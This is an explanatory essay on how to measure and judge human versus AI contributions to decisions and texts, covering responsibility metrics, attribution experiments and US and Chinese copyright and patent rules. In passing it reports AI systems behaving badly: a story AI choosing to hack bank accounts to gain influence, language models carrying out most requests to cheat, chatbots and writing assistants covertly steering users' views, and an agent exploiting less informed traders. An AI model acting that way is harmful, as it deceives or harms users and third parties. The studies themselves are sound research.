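| It needed both signatures | Both | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Either was enough, and both signed at once | Neither | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Either was enough, and the agent signed first | Neither | Agent 1 or 1/2, buyer 0 | 1/2 each, if only who signed counts |

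A more careful buyer could have stopped the contract if the company needed both signatures, but not if either one was enough. The Shapley shares are the same in both cases, but the degrees of responsibility differ.

Someone also has to work out what each possible group of parties would have achieved without the others. A tester can rerun the agent without the buyer's prompt, but has to estimate what the buyer would have saved alone, perhaps from her results in earlier years. The number of groups doubles with each new party, so ten parties form 1,024 possible groups. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining how multiple AI agents behave together, samples groups at random to avoid evaluating every one.

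### How much a person adds to an automated decision

Many companies have people approve or reject what a system recommends. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure how much of the outcome remains unpredictable to someone who knows everything the automation did:

human share = H(outcome, given what the automation did) ÷ H(outcome)

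H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the freight agent recommends approval for half the carriers it reviews and rejection for the other half, and the buyer follows nine in ten recommendations of each kind. Before anyone sees the recommendations, the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, like a coin toss. Once the recommendations are known, 0.47 bits remain, so the buyer's share is 47%. If she followed 99 in 100, her share would be 8%, and if she followed them all, it would be 0.

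Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that identifies targets and has a human operator. They calculated how much a rational operator should rely on the system. When the automation is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20%, even though the operator always has the final say. Leaving time pressure aside, the share is the same whether the operator must authorise each attack or can only veto it. They conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human has much influence.

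They then tested the model on 60 students in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019). The students acted as factory inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a system's verdict. In most conditions, their share was fairly close to the prediction. But for students who were poor at judging the rectangles and had an accurate system, the model predicted a share of 12%, and the measured share was 46%. These students would have made better decisions by following the light, so a larger human contribution isn't always an improvement.

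The formula has three weaknesses as a measure of what people contribute:

- It treats all unpredictability as the person's contribution. The buyer would score 47% whether she overruled one recommendation in ten after careful checks or at random.
- It gives no credit for agreement. A buyer who checked every recommendation and found them all correct would score 0.
- It credits the automation with whatever the person told it beforehand. If the buyer instructed the agent to reject every carrier without a licence and then followed its advice, she would score 0, although her rule decided each case.

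It also requires many decisions under stable conditions, so it cannot be used on a single disaster. In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through unauthorised trading after failing to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign when they ignore a warning that turns out to be right. They propose two measures for single decisions. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person:

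share of information = D(combined, system only) ÷ [D(combined, system only) + D(combined, person only)]

D is the distance between two probability estimates. In one example, a system raises an alarm. The chance of a real problem is 72% based on the alarm alone and 1% based on what the person has seen. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to the 1%, and the person's share of the information is 79%.

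The other measure compares the expected benefit of the person's action with that of the best action available. At 8%, dismissing the alarm was the best choice, so it scores the maximum of 1 even though the problem was real. A person can therefore have a high causal share and still have made a reasonable decision. Both measures assume that the investigator knows what information the person saw and how reliable it was, which is hard to establish for a buyer who spent four minutes on a memo.

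### How much of a text comes from the prompt

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, apply information theory to writing. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and the less probable the text, the higher its "surprisal". If the prompt makes the text much easier to predict, they infer that much of its information came from the person:

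human contribution = (surprisal without the prompt − surprisal with the prompt) ÷ surprisal without the prompt

A text with a surprisal of 100 without the prompt and 40 with it scores 60%. When models wrote news articles, poems and abstracts from prompts that contained a full draft, a summary, a title or just a subject, the scores fell in that order. Human judges agreed with the measure about which of two texts involved more human contribution in 95.93% of 1,500 pairs, but these included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 points, which left out the closest comparisons. In two sample conversations with ChatGPT, an editing request scored 92.86% and a creative writing request scored 16.14%.

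Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found an easy way to manipulate the score. They gave a model only a title and eight random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11, to include in the article. The codes meant nothing, but the articles scored higher than ones written from a summary of the key ideas. A random code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt and almost certain with it, so it gets nearly full credit.

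A text's score is the average of its parts' scores, weighted by surprisal. Suppose an article has a surprisal of 400 and a score of 40%, and someone adds a string of codes with a surprisal of 100 and a score of 95%. The codes account for a fifth of the total surprisal, even if they take up only one line, so the combined score is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 95%, or 51%.

The score also depends on which version of the prompt is on record. With one model, the evaluator rated the same articles 85% human on average when it had the full prompt, and 15% when it had the request without the codes. A company that logs everything sent to the model could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a teacher who sees only what the student typed.

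Even an unaltered record may not show who wrote the prompt. If the buyer had another chatbot write a detailed brief and pasted it in, the measure would count the brief as hers. Amin and colleagues prove that if the same record could have come from a person who contributed a certain amount or from one who contributed nothing, any estimate based on that record alone must be wrong by at least half that amount in one of the two cases. This is a worst case, and they accept that estimates can be accurate on average when people work in familiar ways. For an individual document, they recommend evidence of how it was produced, such as revision histories and authenticated logs.

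### Why word counts mislead

Counting words or sentences is simpler. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study on climate change, reports how much of an AI system's draft the experts kept and how much of the final text was new human work, which is a sensible way to measure how useful the draft was. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) estimates the percentage of a final draft that comes from AI suggestions the writer accepted, but warns that this figure can miss ideas the writer saw in a suggestion and paraphrased or retyped.

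Word counts can understate or overstate a person's contribution to a decision. Suppose the buyer types, "Recommend Halden Freight for one year, whatever the other carriers quote," and the agent writes a 1,000-word memo doing so. She wrote none of the memo, but her instruction fixed both the carrier and the length of the contract. Now suppose she gives no such instruction and the agent picks Halden. If she then rewrites the whole memo in her own style, all the words are hers even though the agent made the choice.

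Xie and colleagues' score improves on a word count because it takes the prompt into account, but it still measures the text, not the decision. In their tests, the same title produced lower scores when they asked for longer articles. The buyer's score would probably also fall if she asked for a four-page memo rather than a two-page one, even though she chose the carrier in both cases. Rerunning the agent with and without her sentence, as in the test of the scholar's research agent, would show whether the sentence determined the choice.

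### What the numbers can be used for

These measures are most useful for comparing ways of working. If a company finds that its reviewers' share is close to zero over a thousand decisions, it should check whether they are reading the recommendations before relying on the reviewers as a safeguard. Chockler and Halpern suggest using degrees of responsibility to find weak points in a system, since a part with a degree of 1 has no backup. Shapley shares can divide a bonus or a fee if the parties agree in advance on what each would have achieved alone. Scores for texts can help compare drafts written by people under the same conditions, but Amin and colleagues argue that a score based only on prompts and outputs should never decide a case against an individual. Anyone who reports such a number should also state which outcome it concerns, who counted as a party and what the comparison was.

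How much each side caused an outcome doesn't show how much each side intended it. The buyer contributed 6 of the 10 points, but she wanted the whole saving. If the agent had intentions, it may have wanted the whole saving too, just as two people carrying a sofa each intend to move all of it. The agent's 4 points would be the same if it were a price-comparison program with no aims. Now suppose the buyer had taken a bribe from the unlicensed carrier and signed the duplicate contract on Thursday to make sure of the deal. Her degree of responsibility would be 0, because the agent had already bound the company, but she would have fully intended the result.

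Chockler and Halpern leave intentions out of their definitions "by design". They separately define a "degree of blame", which depends on what a person believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, which is the degree of responsibility each could expect to have. The degree of blame does not measure intention either, because people can expect a side effect without aiming at it. To find out whether the freight agent aimed to hire an unlicensed carrier, an investigator still has to test whether it would have switched to a licensed one at the same price.

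## How people misjudge who did it

Most people say who did something based on an impression, formed by reading an account of it or remembering taking part, without calculating each party's share. In experiments, these impressions have shifted with details unrelated to who chose what, such as whether a story presents an AI system as one thing or as two parts.

A shift in judgement is biased only if it depends on something irrelevant to the question being judged. If the freight contract turns out badly, that is a good reason to ask who should answer for it, but not to change one's mind about who picked the carrier. Before calling a judgement wrong, an investigator therefore has to know whether the person is judging cause, intention, authorship or responsibility.

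### A bank hack in several versions

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online studies with participants from Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story about a bank hack that cost millions of dollars. In the basic version, a user asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much blame it deserved. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

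The 50 participants in the first study rated the AI 80 and Brown 42 for causing the losses. The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided. The third, also with about 160, swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

| Version of the story | Human, cause | AI, cause | Human, blame | AI, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
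| Brown asks for money; the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| Swapped: the AI tells Brown to hack the bank | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| Swapped: the AI asks for money; Brown chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

The ratings in the first two rows are easy to defend because whoever chose the hack got the higher one, which is roughly what an investigator would find by separating the goal from the means. In earlier experiments with two human characters, people usually picked whoever carried out the act as the main cause. Here they picked Brown when he ordered the hack, although the AI carried it out. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to people thinking that an AI following orders has little freedom to do otherwise.

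The ratings in the third row are harder to defend. In that version, Brown asks for nothing. He tells the AI about his political projects and his wish to fund a campaign, and the AI decides that money would increase its own influence. Yet his ratings hardly fell. Participants may have assumed that he was hinting, but the story does not support that. In a real case, the simplest check is to write down exactly what each person asked for before anyone rates their part.

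Participants also misjudged what would have happened without Brown. In the basic story, his request triggered the hack, so this hack would not have happened without it. Yet the first group put the likelihood of the losses without him at 38 on average, compared with 16 without the AI. Some may have reasoned that another user would eventually have made a similar request. That is sensible, but applying the but-for test properly means considering this particular hack and holding everyone else's conduct fixed.

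The role swap shows a bias toward rating the human higher than the AI. When the party that did the hacking had also chosen to do it, participants rated the human 93 and the AI 80. For the same vague request, they rated the human 51 and the AI 27. When one party explicitly ordered the hack, participants rated the human higher whether the human gave the order or carried it out.

Such a difference is defensible for blame, because Brown knows that hacking a bank is a crime and blaming him may deter others. But the same tendency can do harm when blame falls on an operator who had no real power to intervene. The difference is harder to justify for causation, because the same free choice made the same difference to the bank. Perhaps participants used "cause" partly to mean "at fault". The swapped stories were also not exact mirror images, because they gave the AI a political campaign of its own.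 To correct for this bias, an investigator could replace the names with "the requester" and "the executor", ask a colleague who did what, and reveal which was the machine only when the discussion turns to blame.

### Adding a developer and splitting the machine

The fourth study, with 159 participants in the final analysis, added the company that built the AI. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer knows from testing that the system can suggest attacks on banks, but releases it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the hack, the developer has failed to test it properly. For causing the losses, participants gave the developer 78 in the first version, close to Brown's 86, and 82 in the second, above the AI's 73. So people still hold humans responsible when a machine makes the decisive choice.

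When the AI chose the hack, Brown's rating was 38, down from 51 in the second study, while the AI's did not fall significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding one human mainly reduces how much people attribute to another human. But the story also no longer mentioned Brown's campaign, and it said that he went grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised. The first study's story did not mention the campaign either, and Brown's rating there was 42, so most of the drop may not have come from adding the developer.

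The fifth study split the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and a tool that carried it out. When Brown ordered the hack, this made little difference. When the AI chose it, participants gave the model 69, the tool 78 and Brown only 25. That is well below even the first study's 42, although Brown had typed the same three words. (The paper also reports that splitting the AI lowered its own rating from 80 to 69, but 69 is the model's rating alone. The average for the two parts is about 74.)

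This is the clearest bias in the five studies, because explaining how a machine works does not change what its user asked for. It could easily affect a real inquiry. Suppose a report on the freight contract describes the model, the search tool, the quote database and the signing module, but mentions "the buyer" only once. Readers will probably underrate the buyer's role, even if every statement is true. The report's author can correct for this by describing the people involved in as much detail, including who set the savings target, who let the agent sign and who read the memo. The author can also give some readers a version that treats the system as a single unit and see whether their view of the buyer changes.

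All five studies used the same crime, and the stories stated plainly who had decided what. Real cases are seldom this clear, so people may make larger or different mistakes about them.

### Less credit, but no less blame

People who use generative AI may get less credit for good results but no less blame for bad ones, a claim known as the credit–blame asymmetry. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, examined it with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin has written the post without AI, had a standard language model write it, or used a model trained on Robin's own past writing. The post contains either useful information or harmful disinformation. Each participant read one version and rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

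Using the standard model instead of writing the post without AI lowered Robin's credit by 19 points in Britain, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. It did not significantly reduce Robin's blame in any of the three countries, and in Britain it increased blame by 11 points. A programming error made this comparison impossible in Singapore.

Participants also gave Robin more blame than credit in absolute terms, but they did so even when Robin had used no AI, and points of blame and credit may not be comparable. The changes relative to unassisted writing are better evidence, and they support the asymmetry.

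Much of this difference is defensible. People usually need to show skill or effort to earn credit, but they can be blamed for carelessness alone. Robin only skimmed the post in every version. Similarly, a boy who copies a friend's homework earns no credit for the right answers, but his teacher can still blame him for handing in the wrong ones.

The asymmetry becomes a mistake when people use it to decide who did the work. Suppose a manager credits the agent with finding a bargain if a freight contract goes well, but blames the buyer for hiring a bad carrier if it goes badly. The buyer and the agent did the same things in both cases. A reviewer can avoid this error by recording, before learning how the contract turned out, who set the goal, chose the means and approved the result.

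Participants gave Robin about as much credit for writing with the personalised model as for writing without AI. Some explained that the model drew on Robin's own work, which is a reasonable consideration, since Robin's past writing did contribute something. But Robin put no more thought into this post than a user of the standard model, so the extra credit should not count as evidence that Robin chose what the post said.

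### Leaving the cheating to the machine

In the bank story, Brown's blame fell from 87 to 50 when he asked for money without mentioning the bank. Someone who wants a machine to break the rules therefore has a reason to be vague. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people cheat much more when they can leave the details to the machine.

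In their first study, 597 participants saw ten die rolls and earned as many cents as the numbers reported. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways:

- Rules: they specified what the program should report for each number.
- Examples: they trained it on one of three sets of reports, which were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes.
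- A goal: they turned a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar.

Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so even a slight turn towards profit counted as partial cheating. This exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls.

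The program could raise the profit only by misreporting the rolls. A participant who turned the dial to "maximize profit" was therefore asking for false reports, even without explicitly telling the program to lie. Anyone who looked only at the program's output would think that the program had cheated and that the participant had only asked for profit.

An investigator can correct this impression by finding out which routes to the goal were open and what the person knew about them. Suppose licensed carriers could save a buyer at most 6%. A buyer who had seen their quotes and still demanded 10% was in effect asking for something irregular, while one who had not seen them may have been careless but did not leave the wrongdoing to the agent on purpose. Treating these two buyers differently is not a bias, even though their prompts are identical. It also helps to require users to state in advance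 what the system should do if it cannot reach the target honestly. That would not stop everyone, since about a quarter of participants cheated even when they had to spell out the rules.

People do not always ask machines for more dishonesty than they ask of other people. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, with no significant difference between the two kinds of agent. The difference was small in a fourth study, about declaring income for tax, where participants wanted machines to declare 83% of their income on average and human agents 85%.

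Human and AI agents differed much more in what they did with the instructions. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on cheating to the end of the user's message reduced the models' compliance most. A human agent who refuses draws attention to the request, but an investigator may have to go back to the instructions to discover a request that a machine carried out.

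### Feeling in control

People misjudge their own part as well. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of being the one who acts and brings about the result. Researchers can ask people about this feeling, but the answers may reflect what people think they ought to say, so many use an indirect measure called intentional binding.

In a typical experiment, a participant watches a fast-moving clock hand, presses a key, and hears a tone a fraction of a second later. She then says where the hand was at the press or at the tone. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported that people perceive the two events as closer together when they press the key on purpose, but not when magnetic stimulation of the brain makes the finger twitch. Researchers therefore take a shorter perceived gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

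Critics doubt that the effect depends on intention. Marc Buehner found that the perceived gap also shrinks when a machine presses the key and the observer knows that the press causes the tone. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found a similar effect in virtual reality when participants took no intentional action. If the critics are right, binding shows that someone perceives a causal link, not that she feels she caused the outcome. Even if they are wrong, binding measures how an action felt and cannot show what the person contributed to it.

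How much control people feel depends on more than how much they do. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical draft, cites research in which YouTube's autoplay and recommendations reduced users' sense of agency, and other research in which well-designed automation increased it. The draft attributes the difference to how well the system's actions fit what users already want. If the fit is very close, users may experience the actions as their own, a state the draft calls "proxy agency".

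Its example is an investor whose AI agent has learned from three years of her trades. The agent's choices look like hers, so she approves them all. When the agent begins to exploit less informed traders, she can see the trades but doesn't recognise that she should stop them. The draft predicts that with a personalised system the sense of agency will hold steady or rise as automation increases, and drop only later. It reports no experiment, so this remains a hypothesis.

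People can also feel too little agency. *Owning what one did not make*, a theoretical paper on creative work, cites an experiment in which people felt less agency in a joint task with a robot if they thought it had intentions. Feeling less agency does not reduce anyone's duties. If the buyer had the authority to reject the carrier, she still had it when the agent seemed to be in charge.

Information about the system can change these impressions. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with "Day", a chatbot companion whose conversational goals they did not know at first. When Day kept returning to a subject, participants were more likely to see intentions behind it, and some felt pushed. The researchers then revealed Day's instructions and its goal for each conversation. Some participants felt empowered, while others became disenchanted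 and spoke of puppet strings. It is reasonable to revise one's view after learning the instructions, since they are evidence of who was steering the conversation.

Prediction is a more direct check on proxy agency. Before the investor sees the agent's next ten trades, she could write down which ones she would make. If she approves all ten but predicted only three, the trades fit her taste better than they reflect her decisions. But a user who wrote detailed standing instructions may rightly regard the resulting trades as hers, even if she couldn't have predicted each one.

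### Opinions acquired while writing

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about social media, some with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The assistants shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they held afterwards. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence on them. The researchers thought the shift was probably temporary.

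*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in which an AI assistant suggested biased sentence completions. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. Scientific American reported that warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent this.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why people overlook the AI's influence. When AI suggestions appear at the cursor, writers spend less time retrieving ideas from memory and more time evaluating and developing those suggestions. They still decide what to accept, reject or reword, so they are right to feel in control of those decisions, but they would be wrong to infer that the ideas were also theirs.

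People can adopt an idea from a machine without making a mistake. If the buyer accepts the agent's argument about warehouse overtime because she has checked it, the argument has become one of her reasons, but she would be wrong to believe that she would have thought of it anyway.

Since warnings did not work, records are a better remedy. The buyer could write down what she wants from a freight contract before opening the assistant, then compare that note with the final memo. A difference would show that her view had changed, but not that the assistant changed it, because writing about a subject can also change a person's mind. A company could separate the two effects by having some buyers write with the assistant and others without it, then comparing their conclusions.

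### Whose name goes on the text

People may also know that a machine wrote something and still put only their own name on it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce four postcards from New York and upload them to a website. Each person wrote one postcard themselves, edited up to 30 words of one that GPT-3 had written, chose one of three that GPT-3 had written, and received one they could not change.

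Participants tended to say the AI-written postcards should belong to the AI. But when they filled in the author field, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for any one method. Training the model on a participant's own writing made no significant difference, perhaps because everyone believed their model had been personalised.

In a second study, GPT-3 wrote two postcards for each of 96 people, who were told that one was by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time participants chose authors from a menu that included the AI and Sasha, and 71 credited the AI while 79 credited Sasha. They also felt slightly more ownership of the text when they thought an AI had written it.

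The gap between the AI and Sasha is only eight people. The answer options probably mattered more, since the share crediting the AI rose from less than a quarter to about 74%. However, the two studies also differed in other ways. Anyone who needs accurate declarations should therefore list AI as an option, and ask separately who wrote the text, who decided what it should say and who takes responsibility for it.

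Not crediting the AI on a postcard isn't necessarily dishonest. In the first study, 17 of the 30 participants thought that labelling AI-assisted text should not be compulsory, and some compared the AI to an ordinary tool or a human ghostwriter. People don't expect the sender of a printed birthday card to have written the verse. But the omission is misleading when rules on authorship require disclosure, or when a reader relies on the name to learn who wrote the text.

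Asking people how much a text feels like theirs is no substitute for such questions. In the experiment for *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 people did professional writing tasks with and without AI suggestions. AI help lowered their sense of ownership by 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. Suggestions in their own style restored about 0.43 points, even though they also raised the AI's share of the text by five percentage points.

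Effort spent on a prompt may have a similar effect. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites research linking longer prompts to a stronger sense of personal investment in AI-written text. Some of this feeling is justified, because a long prompt may contain real decisions. But people can also overestimate how distinctive their guidance was. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) describes respondents who felt they had adapted an AI to themselves in a unique way and made it "their AI", although people used similar methods.

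The same paper leaves open whether showing people a history of their prompts, edits and rejections would help them judge their own contribution better. For now, an investigator should work directly from that history and use the person's own estimate only as evidence of how the work felt.

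## Deciding who is the author or inventor

Being named on a copyright registration, a patent or a scientific paper brings rights or reputation, so institutions have had to decide what someone must do to earn it. They credit different parts of joint work. US copyright goes to whoever determines the expression, meaning the actual words or images, while a US patent goes to whoever has the idea. Scientific journals also expect an author to take responsibility for the result. A person who works with an AI system can therefore be a text's author without being the inventor of the device the text describes.

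### Human authorship in US copyright

The human authorship rule comes from the US Constitution, which lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights in their writings, and from court decisions about who counts as an author. Before any court ruled on AI, courts had refused to protect photographs a monkey took and messages that believers attributed to spirits, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025).

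The first ruling on AI came in 2023, in Thaler v. Perlmutter. Stephen Thaler had tried to register an image that he said an algorithm had created autonomously. When the Copyright Office refused, he sued its head, Shira Perlmutter, and lost. Mukherjee and Chang report that an appeals court also ruled against him in 2025, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The case was fairly easy because Thaler himself said he had played no part in generating the image, so it did not settle how much a person has to do to count as the author.

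To decide who is an author, the Copyright Office relies on older cases. In 1884, the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait photograph because the photographer had posed the sitter and chosen the costume and draperies. In a later dispute over a sculpture, an appeals court held that the client did not become an author by commissioning the work and giving detailed suggestions. The artist who designed and made it was an author. In a third case, a man told a printer exactly how to rescale and reletter a set of maps. He was the author of the resulting maps because the printer did not change the substance of his work.

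Under these decisions, a person can delegate the execution and still be the author, but only if they leave few choices to whoever carries it out. Setting the goal is not enough, because a goal is an idea and copyright does not protect ideas.

### Why prompts alone are not enough

The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not make someone the author of an AI system's output. A user may describe in detail what they want, but the system determines how to express it. The Office illustrated this with a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe. The picture contained all of these, but the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists details the prompt did not specify, including the cat's breed, size, pose and expression. The picture also included a human hand that the prompt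 had not mentioned.

Trying more prompts does not strengthen a user's claim to be the author of an AI-generated picture. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that effort without originality does not earn copyright, and the U.S. Copyright Office thinks that a user who stops at the 200th picture has accepted the system's interpretation of the prompt rather than created it.

The Office also notes that the same prompt can produce different pictures. This is weaker evidence of a lack of control than it seems, because users of the image generator Midjourney can fix the random starting point, called a seed, and get nearly the same picture every time. They still wouldn't have chosen the cat's breed, and control over a feature depends on whether the person decided on it, not on whether it can be repeated.

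People can hold copyright in parts of an AI-assisted work. Someone who uploads her own drawing has rights in whatever parts of it remain perceptible in the output. She can also protect creative changes she makes to the output, or a creative selection and arrangement of several outputs. In Kristina Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, copyright covers the text and the arrangement of text and pictures, which Kashtanova created, but not the pictures, which Midjourney generated. The U.S. Copyright Office has registered hundreds of works with AI-generated material on similar terms.

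*Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, explains that people who ask an AI for ideas and then develop them in their own words can keep their copyright. But if the person has the idea and the AI writes the text, nobody has copyright in the text.

Perlmutter defended the rule in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), saying that copyright should not cover "material whose expressive elements are determined by a machine". This treats an AI system much like a partial agent, whether or not it has intentions. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, but an AI system could not be a joint author even with that intention, because it is not human.

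Another law firm's analysis, Perkins Coie's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance*, objects that the Office never clearly explains why someone who directs an AI closely enough cannot be an author, when someone who oversees a human artist may become a joint author. The sculpture case partly answers this objection, because detailed suggestions to a human artist were not enough either. But a sufficiently detailed prompt might leave an AI as few choices as the printer of the maps had. Some commenters told the Office that a few exceptional prompts might qualify, and the Office has said it will reconsider as the technology changes.

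### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen's case is a harder test of the rule than Thaler's. Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He said he had entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times, and he also edited the result. The Copyright Office asked him to exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim and refused to register the picture when he would not.

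Allen sued in September 2024. According to *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Law360's list of its news coverage of the case, he said in August 2025 that his use of AI was like using a camera. In January 2026, the Office asked the court to uphold its refusal, arguing that Allen was claiming expression that Midjourney had created. The page listed no ruling as of June 2026.

Allen's comparison is somewhat persuasive. A tourist who photographs a forest chooses the view and the moment but not the position of any leaf, and still gets copyright in the photograph. The Office could reply that a camera records what is in front of it, whereas Midjourney generates whatever the prompt leaves out. That difference is real, but it concerns where the other details come from, not how much the person chose. If the court looks only at the person's choices, it will have trouble explaining why the tourist gets copyright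 for making two choices when Allen made hundreds and does not.

### Chinese courts on AI-generated works

In Li v. Liu (2023), the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright protection to an AI-generated image. Mukherjee and Chang report that the court considered the plaintiff's detailed prompts and repeated adjustments a sufficient "intellectual investment". This fits the view of AI as an instrument, whereas the US Copyright Office treats the system more like a sculptor who makes his own choices.

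Chinese courts have disagreed about whether to protect AI-generated content. In 2019, the Beijing Internet Court refused to protect content that software had generated autonomously, reasoning that only natural persons create works. Later that year, a court in Shenzhen protected a news article written by AI because people had selected the data, designed the templates and set the conditions that triggered publication. They made all these choices before the article existed. By that reasoning, whoever writes an AI agent's standing instructions could have a better claim to its output than the user who types a request.

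### Conception in patent law

Under US law, a person must have conceived an invention to be its inventor. Courts define conception as "the complete performance of the mental part of the inventive act". Building the invention and showing that it works, which lawyers call reduction to practice, does not make someone an inventor. An engineer who works out every detail of a new valve is its inventor even if a technician builds it.

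An AI system cannot be an inventor either. Thaler also applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency beacon, naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor. Patent offices and courts in the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Europe rejected the applications. South Africa granted a patent, but its patent office does not examine whether applications meet the usual requirements.

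These cases were also fairly easy, because nobody claimed that a human had helped with the inventions. When a person does take part, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has to decide how much is enough, and it has changed its approach. In February 2024, it borrowed a test from Pannu v. Iolab, a case about joint inventors. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* quotes the three factors, which require each inventor to have:

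- contributed significantly to the conception of the invention;
- made a contribution that is not insignificant in quality compared with the whole invention;
- done more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art.

The USPTO applied these factors even to one person working alone with an AI. That person had to contribute significantly to every claim (each numbered statement of what the patent covers).

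The USPTO withdrew this guidance completely in November 2025. The agency now says that the Pannu factors apply only when several people may be joint inventors, and that an AI system cannot be a joint inventor because it is not a person. USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) describes AI systems as tools, applies the same standard to all inventions, and presumes that the people named on an application are the actual inventors.

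The USPTO is right that a lone user and an AI system cannot be joint inventors. But under the 2024 test, examiners also had to consider whether the person had contributed enough. The law still requires the person to have conceived the invention, but under the new guidance examiners presume that the named inventor is the actual inventor, so they have little reason to check.

### When the AI had the decisive idea

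Mukherjee and Chang imagine researchers who ask an AI system for a drug and get a new molecule that none of them had thought of. If they gave the system only the disease and some general aims, they probably did not contribute significantly to a claim on the molecule itself, and so would have failed the 2024 test. The 2025 guidance doesn't clearly improve their position, because calling the AI a tool rules it out as the inventor without establishing that the researchers conceived the molecule.

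A person who recognises the value of an invention produced by AI could argue that they discovered it at that point, since the patent statute defines an inventor as someone who "invented or discovered" the subject matter. This argument is difficult because the USPTO quotes the Supreme Court's statement that "invention" refers to the inventor's conception, and recognising a good answer is different from thinking of it.

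The researchers could still get a patent under the presumption. A competitor accused of infringement could then challenge the patent in court, where the USPTO's guidance is not binding, and ask to see the records of how the researchers found the molecule. If the records showed that the AI had supplied the whole idea, the patent might be invalid. The present rule may therefore make such patents easier to get but less secure, and it gives applicants a reason not to keep detailed records.

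The AI's role also complicates other patent requirements. An application must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, which is harder if nobody understands how the AI arrived at the solution. The invention must also be non-obvious to that person. Mukherjee and Chang ask whether something is still non-obvious if an AI can generate it. The doubt would be greatest if any competitor could have got the same molecule with the same request.

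### Who signs a scientific paper

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest total length of cable that joins a group of towns. A linear-time algorithm takes a number of steps that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. One existing method ran in linear time but relied on random choices, and another came extremely close to linear time without them. Whether an algorithm could run in linear time without random choices had been an open problem for decades.

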